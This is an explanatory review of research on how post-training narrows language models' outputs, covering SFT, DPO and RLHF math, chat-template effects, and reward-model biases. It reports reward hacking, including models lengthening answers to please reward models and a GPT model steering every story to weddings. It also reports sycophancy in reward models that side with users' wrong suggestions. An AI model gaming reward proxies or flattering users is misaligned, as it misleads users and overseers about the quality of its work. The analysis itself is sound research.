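Some of the disagreement comes from the training data. A stage can only remove variety that is still there, and Olmo 3 Think had little left after learning from two teachers. DPO removed about a tenth of what remained in Think but more than a third of what remained in Instruct. A small drop at DPO may therefore reflect the SFT examples more than DPO itself. The preference pairs also differed. A GPT model judged some of Instruct's pairs, so even its larger drop doesn't measure the effect of human raters.

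The stage that appears responsible can also depend on the measure. Suppose ten replies from a base model contain eight different answers, ten from the SFT model contain three, and ten from the DPO model contain one. Most of the variety is lost during SFT if we count different answers, but all of it is lost during DPO by Liu's main measure, which detects only complete agreement. Measures of wording and meaning can even move in opposite directions. In the Think line's stories, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell by more than half.

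The skew also depends on the task. Tulu 3's factual answers almost never collapsed into a single group in Liu's test, but West and Potts found that its random numbers were more skewed after DPO than after SFT. A preference stage could leave a model with several ways to answer a health question and still make it choose 7 more often when asked for a random number. Averages over summaries, code and essays are therefore weak evidence about arbitrary choices.

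Karouzos and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier research, where researchers attributed the loss of variety in stories to DPO and the loss in reasoning to SFT. These findings needn't conflict if the stage where the loss shows up depends on the data and task.

### The chat template as a confound

Researchers usually give a base model plain text and a tuned model a chat template, which adds labels and special tokens to mark the user's and assistant's turns, so the prompt changes along with the model. Khoriaty and colleagues tested OLMo-2 this way, so the large drop they found between the base and SFT models includes any effect of the template. Their comparison of SFT with DPO doesn't have this problem, since both models used a template.

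*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by giving tuned models the same requests with and without the template. The researchers tested five models on nine tasks, and the plain request produced more varied outputs in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, the diversity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's outputs was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When the researchers asked for a random news story 1,024 times, the plain request produced headlines on sports, health, politics and other subjects, while the template produced mostly science headlines.

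One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had no preference training. Its diversity on the same story task was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it, so a template can narrow a model's outputs even without preference training.

Special tokens explain only part of the effect. Replacing them with meaningless tokens, or using plain labels for the user and assistant, increased diversity somewhat, but removing all the formatting increased it more. In another test, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the same examples with and without the template. The version trained and tested without the template gave more varied answers on two sets of factual questions and three sets of story prompts, but less varied book recommendations.

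The template's effect is a product of tuning, because the base model never learned to treat these markers as the start of an assistant's reply. Chatbot users also normally get the template, so subtracting its effect as measurement error would be a mistake. Without the template, a tuned model can continue the text of a request instead of answering it, which adds variety of little use. In Yun and colleagues' tests, a reward model rated the replies produced with the template higher.

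The template is unlikely to explain the whole difference between base and tuned models, because most of the gap remained when Jang and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same prompt. Reasoning before an answer doesn't seem to explain it either. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of the Think models, on almost every task the answers were no more varied.

### How to isolate the ratings

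A useful first step would be to repeat Ansari's calculation on all four stages of OLMo-2-7B. Ansari measured only the first and last stages, but the intermediate checkpoints are public, so it would be easy to find out how much of the increase in skew came at SFT and how much at DPO. Using the same plain prompt for all four stages, and then the same chat template for the three tuned ones, would help separate the effect of training from that of the prompt format.

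But this would still measure the whole DPO stage. To isolate the ratings, researchers would need to start several copies of one SFT model and train them on the same prompts and the same pairs of answers, for the same number of steps. Only the verdicts would differ:

| Copy | Verdicts on each pair | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rated | The raters' real choices | The full effect of preference training |
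| Random | A coin flip for every pair | The effect of the procedure without informative ratings |
| Balanced | Real choices, except for coin flips on arbitrary requests | Whether ratings of other answers affect arbitrary choices |

If the rated copy leaned toward 7 much more than the random copy, the ratings would have caused the difference. If both leaned toward 7 equally, the cause would have to be something else in the training, such as the objective or the text of the answers.

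The random copy is necessary because DPO can change the model's outputs even when coin flips favour neither answer. On average, the DPO loss is lowest when the two answers keep their relative probabilities from the SFT model, but DPO can still make both less likely and shift probability to a third. A model can also memorize accidental patterns in a single set of flips. Repeating the experiment with new flips and random seeds would show whether the same number won each time.

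The balanced copy would separate two ways raters could influence an arbitrary choice. They might choose 7 over 4 in direct comparisons, or their general preference for familiar, confident answers might carry over to requests for numbers. If the balanced copy leaned toward 7 as strongly as the rated one, raters' choices between numbers wouldn't be needed to explain the skew.

The same design would work for RLHF. Researchers would train a separate reward model on each set of verdicts and keep the KL penalty and all other settings constant.

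## Why would preference training narrow choices that raters do not care about?

If raters don't care whether a model answers 7 or 4, preference training should in theory not change the balance between the two answers. At the optimum of the usual training objective, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had before training. A new skew between them needs another explanation. Researchers have proposed several, which differ in which answers they predict the model will favour.

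### The optimum with a KL penalty

In RLHF, training adjusts the probability P(y) of each answer y to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model:

Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) ln[P(y) / P_ref(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which accounts for the fact that the probabilities must sum to one. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each P(y) is zero:

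r(y) − β(ln[P(y) / P_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for P(y) gives

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any other distribution P falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the KL divergence between P and P*. There is therefore only one optimum, and maximizing the objective is the same as matching P*.

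To compare two answers, divide one probability by the other, which cancels Z:

P*(7) / P*(4) = P_ref(7) / P_ref(4) × exp([r(7) − r(4)]/β)

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio doesn't change, whatever β is. Suppose the SFT model picks 7 with probability 0.15 and each of the other nine numbers with probability 0.094. Ideal training with equal rewards would leave these probabilities unchanged. If the model also gave some replies without a number, and these earned less, every number would become more likely by the same factor. The valid mass would rise, but the distribution over valid answers would stay the same. This also holds for DPO, whose loss comes from the same formula.

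The formula describes what training aims for, which may not be what it achieves. It assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains. But a model uses the same parameters for every request, so training that makes it more confident in its answers to factual questions could also make it more confident in choosing 7. Developers also often stop training before it reaches the optimum.

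### Small errors in the reward

Because the reward is in an exponent, even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. With β at 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by *e*², or about 7.4. The table shows the result when ten numbers are equally likely in the reference model and 7 gets a reward 0.1 higher than the other nine.

| β | Odds of 7 over any other number | Probability of 7 |
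|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.96% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats this sensitivity as a main cause of lost diversity. Its example of a low β is 0.001, at which the optimum is effectively a single answer.

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling both β and the rewards leaves the optimum unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model, which is standard for reward models, ties that scale to raters' choices by setting the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])). Under this model, if the reward for 7 is 0.1 higher than the reward for 4, raters choose 7 over 4 about 52.5 percent of the time.

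Xiao and colleagues use an even closer split, in which 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 when β is 0.05 and by 55 when β is 0.01. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the majority's answer every time.

The reward gap could also arise by chance. Suppose raters have no preference between 7 and 4 but must choose, so they pick at random. In 100 comparisons, the split will typically differ from 50–50 by about five percentage points, which produces a false reward gap of about 0.2. With β at 0.05, that gap changes the model's odds of choosing one number over the other by a factor of about 55. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical gap shrinks to 0.02 and the factor to 1.5. Few preference datasets are likely to contain thousands of comparisons between 7 and 4, so a reward model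 would have to score the numbers mostly by generalizing from other text. Its errors could then be larger and systematic, like the known biases toward length and style.

If random errors were the main cause, separately trained models should have different favourite numbers. They often do when the range extends past 10. But most tuned models favour 7 from 1 to 10, and the models Ansari tested, from seven developers, almost never chose multiples of 10 from 1 to 100. Random errors wouldn't lead so many models to the same preferences.

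### A preference for familiar text

A shared bias among raters could. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour typical text even when it is no better. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and of higher quality. As a measure of typicality, they use the log-probability that a base model gives an answer, which they add to the reward with a weight α:

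r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln P_ref(y)

(They include a noise term as well, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.) Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

P*(y) ∝ P_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When the true rewards are equal, training raises the reference distribution to a power greater than one and rescales it. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but training builds the change into the model.

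For example, if α is 0.2 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 5. If 7 starts with a probability of 0.15 and the other nine numbers are equally likely, 7 is 1.59 times as likely as each of them. Raising 1.59 to the fifth power gives about 10.1, so the new probability of 7 is 10.1 / (10.1 + 9), or 0.53. With an exponent of 10, it would be 0.92. If all ten numbers were equally likely to begin with, no exponent would change their probabilities, so this bias can only enlarge an existing skew.

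Collecting more ratings would reduce the noise from raters choosing at random, but it wouldn't prevent the narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that a reward model that perfectly estimates raters' preferences will also reproduce their typicality bias.

The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A one-standard-deviation increase in the typicality difference raised the odds of the higher rating by 42 to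 47 percent. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

But equally correct replies can differ in quality. A clear, well-organized reply could be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, and the analysis would count some of that difference as typicality bias.

In a broader check, *Verbalized Sampling* tests five base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50. This evidence is weaker because the pairs weren't matched for quality. In one of the datasets, the verdicts came from GPT-4, so agreement with them doesn't directly reflect human psychology.

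A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token reply, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.05, the exponent is then 1.06, and the probability of a 7 would rise only from 0.15 to 0.153. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 12.4 and a probability of 0.97.

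For a single-token answer, the average and the total are the same, so the larger exponent might be right for numbers. But that assumes raters reward familiar numbers as strongly per token as they reward familiar prose, which we can't test with HelpSteer's ratings of full replies.

The formula also uses one distribution for two purposes. A base model is a reasonable guide to what raters find familiar, but developers usually measure the KL penalty from the SFT model. Keeping the two separate gives, for equal true rewards,

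P*(y) ∝ P_SFT(y) × P_base(y)^(α/β)

The most likely answer now depends on both the base model and the SFT model. An answer that SFT made common could remain the most likely even if the base model rarely gave it.

### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective often produces collapse by design, even when many answers earn the same reward. This is compatible with the result that equally rewarded answers keep their ratios. Suppose a reference model gives one correct answer with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.005, and is wrong the rest of the time. If training rewards both correct answers equally and applies only a weak penalty, the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones end up at about 0.99 and 0.01. The ratio between them is still 100 to 1, but the leading answer's share has almost doubled.

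*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that lowering β can't bring back the rare correct answer, because β doesn't affect the ratio between equally rewarded answers. This would explain why a model gives fewer distinct solutions to a maths problem after training. It wouldn't explain Ansari's results, because dividing by the probability mass on valid replies already accounts for the loss of invalid ones.

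Xiao and colleagues criticize the objective for a related reason. They want a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it, at least on matters of taste. Standard RLHF doesn't do this even with a perfect reward model, because the KL penalty carries over the reference model's own preferences. For two answers and a β of 1, the result is proportional to the product of the two preferences:

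P_RLHF(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × P_raters(y)

One of Xiao and colleagues' sample prompts asks the model to suggest a drink. Suppose the SFT model says coffee 90 percent of the time and tea 10 percent, while 60 percent of raters prefer tea. Multiplying each drink's probability by the share of raters who prefer it gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for tea, so the trained model still says coffee 86 percent of the time. If the raters were evenly split, it would stay at 90 percent. In the extreme case, the SFT model gives an answer almost no probability and the ratings can barely raise it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

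They found conditions close to the extreme case in practice. When they generated pairs of replies with Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. The probability of a reply is a product with one factor per token, so a long reply can be vastly less probable than a short one. Numbers from 1 to 10 don't differ this much in length, so the extreme case is less likely for them. For arbitrary choices, preference collapse mainly explains why an existing skew survives training, not why it grows.

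Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how probabilities change during training. They analyse a simplified learner that picks from a list of outcomes and adjusts its probabilities to increase the average reward, with no KL penalty. Each outcome has an advantage *a*, which is its reward minus the current average. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

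d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so if two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster. As its probability rises, it gains faster still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is unavoidable, even among outcomes with equal rewards.

The equation predicts no narrowing when every outcome ties, because all the advantages are then zero and the log-odds don't change. Narrowing requires a worse outcome for the tied ones to displace. Suppose ten numbers each earn a reward of 1 and a single unusable reply earns 0. The unusable reply starts with half of the probability, and 7 starts with 15 percent of the other half. Solving the equation for this case shows that 7's share of the valid answers rises to only about 20 percent by the time valid answers have 99 percent of the probability.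 A KL penalty would also oppose this drift, because at the penalized optimum the numbers have their original probability ratios.

Real training also involves random sampling, which can break a tie between equally rewarded choices. Sinha and colleagues trained a program to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against others in its group. The program concentrated on one region, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. It reached all four when the researchers divided each reward by how often that outcome occurred.

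The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes mode collapse to the way reinforcement learning updates a model. It describes an alternative in which each action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement.

It is unclear how far the grid result applies to language models. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 were trained without a KL penalty and still kept most of the base model's diversity. Their diversity might have collapsed with longer training, but it didn't collapse quickly.

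### Narrowing without any preferences

A model can also learn to produce one answer more often than others by imitation. SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the examples. If the examples come from a teacher model that outputs the number 7 in 90 percent of its replies, a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same.

The way examples are generated can make the student more skewed than its teacher. Sampling from the teacher at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each single-token answer before rescaling. If the teacher gives 7 a probability of 0.15 and splits the rest equally among nine other answers, 7 would make up about 22 percent of the examples. With greedy decoding, every example would be a 7. Using one or two teachers for many requests spreads the same tendencies widely, including any that came from a teacher's own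 preference training.

SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers, though. Experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) show that it can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning could also bring a model closer to the target, whether it started out too varied or not varied enough. So when SFT produces a strong preference for 7, the training examples are the natural place to look for the cause.

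In self-distillation, a model serves as its own teacher. This can also reduce variety, as the title of *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* indicates.

### Can sharpening explain the preference for 17?

The explanations predict different winners:

| Explanation | Number that should gain |
|---|---|
| Exact optimum with equal rewards | None |
| Coin-flip verdicts | A different one in each training run |
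| Typicality bias | The one most familiar from pretraining |
| Maximizing average reward without a penalty | The one already ahead |
| Imitation | The teacher's favourite |

In the simplest version of typicality bias, the base model is the reference and tuning raises its distribution to a power. This sharpening never changes how answers rank by probability, so the base model's most likely answer should also be the tuned model's. When Ansari's 15 pairs of models picked a number from 1 to 30, this was true of only three pairs.

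Sharpening could plausibly account for two of those three. The probability of 17 rose from 0.199 to 0.957 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.057 to 0.070 in SmolLM2-1.7B. If the other 29 numbers were equally likely, exponents of about 3.3 and 1.4, respectively, would produce these changes.

In other pairs, the probability of 17 moved in the opposite direction from what sharpening would produce. In the base version of Gemma-3-4b, 17 was 0.92 times as likely as under a uniform distribution, and about half as likely as the model's top number, 5. Sharpening would have made 17 even less likely, but it became almost certain, at 29.99 times the uniform rate. In the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, 17 was the most likely number, at 5.34 times the uniform rate, but it fell to 0.01 times. It also fell in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 4.63 times to 0.10. Applying an exponent above 1 to these base distributions could not have produced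 these changes.

Sharpening also does not easily explain why tuned models avoid round numbers. When choosing a number from 1 to 100, base models picked multiples of 10 at close to the uniform rate, and more of them favoured 50 than any other number. Sharpening their distributions should have produced several tuned models that usually answer 50.

Reward gaps could explain the change in Gemma. The odds of 17 over 5 rose by a factor of at least 4,900. If the base model were the reference and β were 0.05, this would take a reward gap of about 0.42, which corresponds to raters choosing 17 over 5 about 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.01, a 52 percent preference would be enough. Raters might prefer 17 if it looks more random to them than 5, in which case they weren't indifferent to the choice. But some set of reward gaps can explain any favourite, so this explanation needs independent evidence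 from the reward scores or the verdicts.

These results don't rule out sharpening, because the base model is probably the wrong model to compare against. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model, which Ansari didn't measure. Suppose SFT had raised Gemma's probability of 17 to 0.15 and left the other 29 numbers equally likely. Sharpening with an exponent of about 7 would then raise that probability to 0.9996. SFT could also have moved Qwen3-1.7B's preference from 17 to 15 before any preference training began.

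A base model's favourite also depends on the prompt, so 17 might have been Gemma's favourite with other wording. And some of the tuned models may not have had preference training, in which case their favourites are not evidence for or against typicality bias in ratings.

Comparing the public OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from before and after DPO would be a fairer test. Researchers could plot each number's log-probability after DPO against its log-probability before. If DPO kept the ratios between the numbers' probabilities, the points would lie on a line with a slope of 1. If it sharpened the SFT distribution, the slope would be steeper, while reward errors specific to certain numbers would scatter the points. To look for typicality bias, researchers could check whether the numbers that gained most from DPO were also the most probable under the base model.

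## How do irrelevant features come to be rewarded?

A reward gap between 7 and 4 could explain why a tuned model favours one of them, but we would need evidence that such gaps exist. Researchers haven't focused on numbers, but they have found gaps for other features that have little to do with an answer's quality, such as its length or whether it contains a web address. Often the feature is slightly more common in the answers that raters chose, and the reward model learns to use it as a proxy for quality.

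### Length

Developers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) traced the effect from the preference data to the outputs on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on technical forums. In RLCD, a language model wrote both good and bad replies on instruction, without raters.

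| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

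On WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. Yet when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, the scores rose strongly with length, and RLHF more than doubled the length of the answers. The researchers then compared the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. These were almost the same, so nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers.

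They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

A model trained on this reward beat the SFT model about as often as one trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons, while the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Length is therefore not entirely irrelevant, since a longer answer can contain more information.

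The researchers tracked the reward model's predictions for each training pair to see how a slight length imbalance became a strong correlation. For most pairs, the model gave the two answers nearly equal scores throughout training. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong. Rebalancing the WebGPT data by length removed the correlation but cut the model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. Apart from length, the model had apparently learned little about what people preferred. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after rebalancing.

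### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers usually differ from short ones in more than length, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* isolates a feature by editing it in and out of an answer. A language model first rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. It then rewrites the result to remove the feature. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting introduces other changes that both rewrites share.

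They made such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, and tested 100 for each feature. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the version with the feature higher. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of three people.

A high skew rate isn't necessarily a fault. The models chose the list 89.5 percent of the time, but people preferred lists about as often, so the miscalibration rate was only about 15 percent. The miscalibration rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4 percent over all five features. Commercial chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

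The miscalibration rate is hard to interpret when people are indifferent. If the three raters choose at random, any reward model, biased or not, will disagree with their majority verdict half the time. The skew rate is therefore more useful for arbitrary choices. A researcher could easily measure it for numbers by scoring the replies "7" and "4" to many wordings of the same request.

The paper also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data to look for the source of the biases. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent, a small imbalance given how often the trained models disagreed with people about jargon. This resembles what happened with length, but lists or jargon might also have appeared more often in answers that were better for other reasons.

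To correct the biases, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. After further training on these pairs, average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The training overcorrected for these two features because the new pairs always put them in the rejected answer, while the reward models' initial preference was no stronger than people's for lists and somewhat weaker for flattery. The improvements show that new data can change a reward model's biases, but not that the old data caused them.

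### Biases in newer reward models

Some newer reward models have overcorrected for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models at or near the top of a public ranking, and an older one built on a small model called DeBERTa. For school maths problems, it paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one more than twice as long. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The older model did better when the correct answer was long, but several of the newer models did worse. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

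Other biases remain. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models also favoured options in certain positions in a list. They sided with a user's wrong suggestion on 24 to 63 percent of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

Fein and colleagues also report that reward models favour or penalize the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they calculated how probable a reply was under that model, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the reply is unusually typical of that model. Across 4,800 replies, the average absolute correlation between this value and the reward was about 0.1. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Squaring these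 figures gives about 1 percent of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4 to 16 percent for individual models.

If a preference for Qwen's style is real, it could help spread a model family's habits, including the names it uses most often. But the researchers didn't vary the style while keeping the content fixed. The replies came from 24 language models of varying ability, and if the better replies happened to resemble Qwen's, a reward model that scored better replies higher would show the same correlation.

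Fein and colleagues reduced some of the biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, then removed the component along the difference between the two averages. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and similar corrections reduced the length and position biases, with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The method worked poorly for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. The study didn't measure how much of each bias a language model would pick up during RLHF.

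### Looking for features nobody suspected

Paired edits require the researcher to guess which feature matters. Regression can test many at once on existing answers. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, were "spoiler features" that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted the equation

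r(t) = αᵢ + Σ β_f x_f(t) + error

Here r(t) is the reward for text t, and x_f(t) is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 otherwise. The constant αᵢ accounts for the prompt. The coefficient β_f, which the paper calls the feature imprint, is the extra reward that goes with the feature when the other listed features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues applied the equation to an open-source reward model before and after it was trained on the Anthropic pairs. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For scale, the final rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Earlier data had therefore taught the model to reward eloquence, and the new training only partly undid this. A developer who searched only the latest preference dataset could miss the source.

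After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26 percent of pairs. Some of those human choices may be poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo's markings supported the human choice in only 34 percent of pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86 percent where it agreed both times. However, the two models could also share a bias. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with the human choices.

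The regression can be misleading if a feature is missing from the list. For example, if eloquent replies also tend to be better organized and nobody has marked organization, the coefficient for eloquence will include some of the effect of organization.

A third method is to look for features inside the reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as a polite phrase. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* trained autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with about 32,000 features per layer. It used a quick approximation to find the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most, then removed each in turn and measured how the reward changed.

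Some of the features were superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, as did an exchange in which the assistant admits it was wrong and the user was right. Web addresses and the words "I don't know" lowered the reward. Removing the matching features usually closed only part of the gap in reward, so the reward model must also have responded to other things in the text.

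A reader of the post searched the training data for two of these features. When only one answer in a pair contained a web address starting with "https://", that answer was rejected 83 percent of the time (940 of 1,139 pairs). For "I don't know", the figure was 58 percent. These counts make the training data a likely source of the biases, especially the one against web addresses.

The post examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, and its author thought the reward model was poor. A reader asked whether the method was better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they had in common, and testing the guess with an edit. The author replied that an edit can change several things by accident, and that the autoencoder can show which rewarded features the edit added or removed.

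### Do raters like words such as "delve"?

Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human raters might be responsible. They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from the first half of each. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of those more often than the human authors did. Because this comparison covers all of post-training, not just the effect of ratings, the researchers ran a separate experiment on ratings.

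The researchers had the tuned model write many versions of each abstract and scored each version by how heavily it used the words that had become more common after tuning. They then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version scored much higher than the other. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters from the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4 percent favoured the higher-scoring version.

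Juzek and Ward report this as significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a regression that accounts for these repeated ratings, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from one half, the share expected from indifferent raters. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above an even split (p ≈ 0.13).

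Even if the preference is real, it applies to whole abstracts full of such words, so the effect of any single word is probably smaller. Training with a weak KL penalty could still amplify a small reward gap, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened in Llama's training. The versions might also have differed in sentence structure or other aspects of style.

The experiment didn't test whether raters like "delve", because the researchers removed versions containing the best-known chatbot words. Their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had suggested that people may react to that word differently from other overused ones. The same may now be true of "nuanced". When the high-scoring version in a pair contained that word, 46.6 percent of ratings favoured the high-scoring version, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after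 collecting the data, so it needs a new test. If the result is confirmed, today's raters may dislike a word that earlier raters helped to spread.

### Weddings and goblins

A model can also learn a habit from a reward even if no human preferred that habit. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes how OpenAI researchers accidentally overtrained a GPT model on a reward for positive sentiment. Its text then ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The model usually found a plausible way to bring the story to a wedding, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began a new one about a wedding. A commenter suggested that the sentiment model was weak and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

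This anecdote is second-hand and comes without published reward scores or training details. The reward came from a sentiment predictor, so the anecdote isn't evidence about what raters prefer. It does suggest how a broad goal can favour one arbitrary answer, since a story can be happy in many ways and one of them only has to score slightly higher than the rest to be favoured.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a similar habit. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4, and staff found that many of the mentions were in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often,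 on average, as other responses did.

The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving outputs with those words higher scores on average in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

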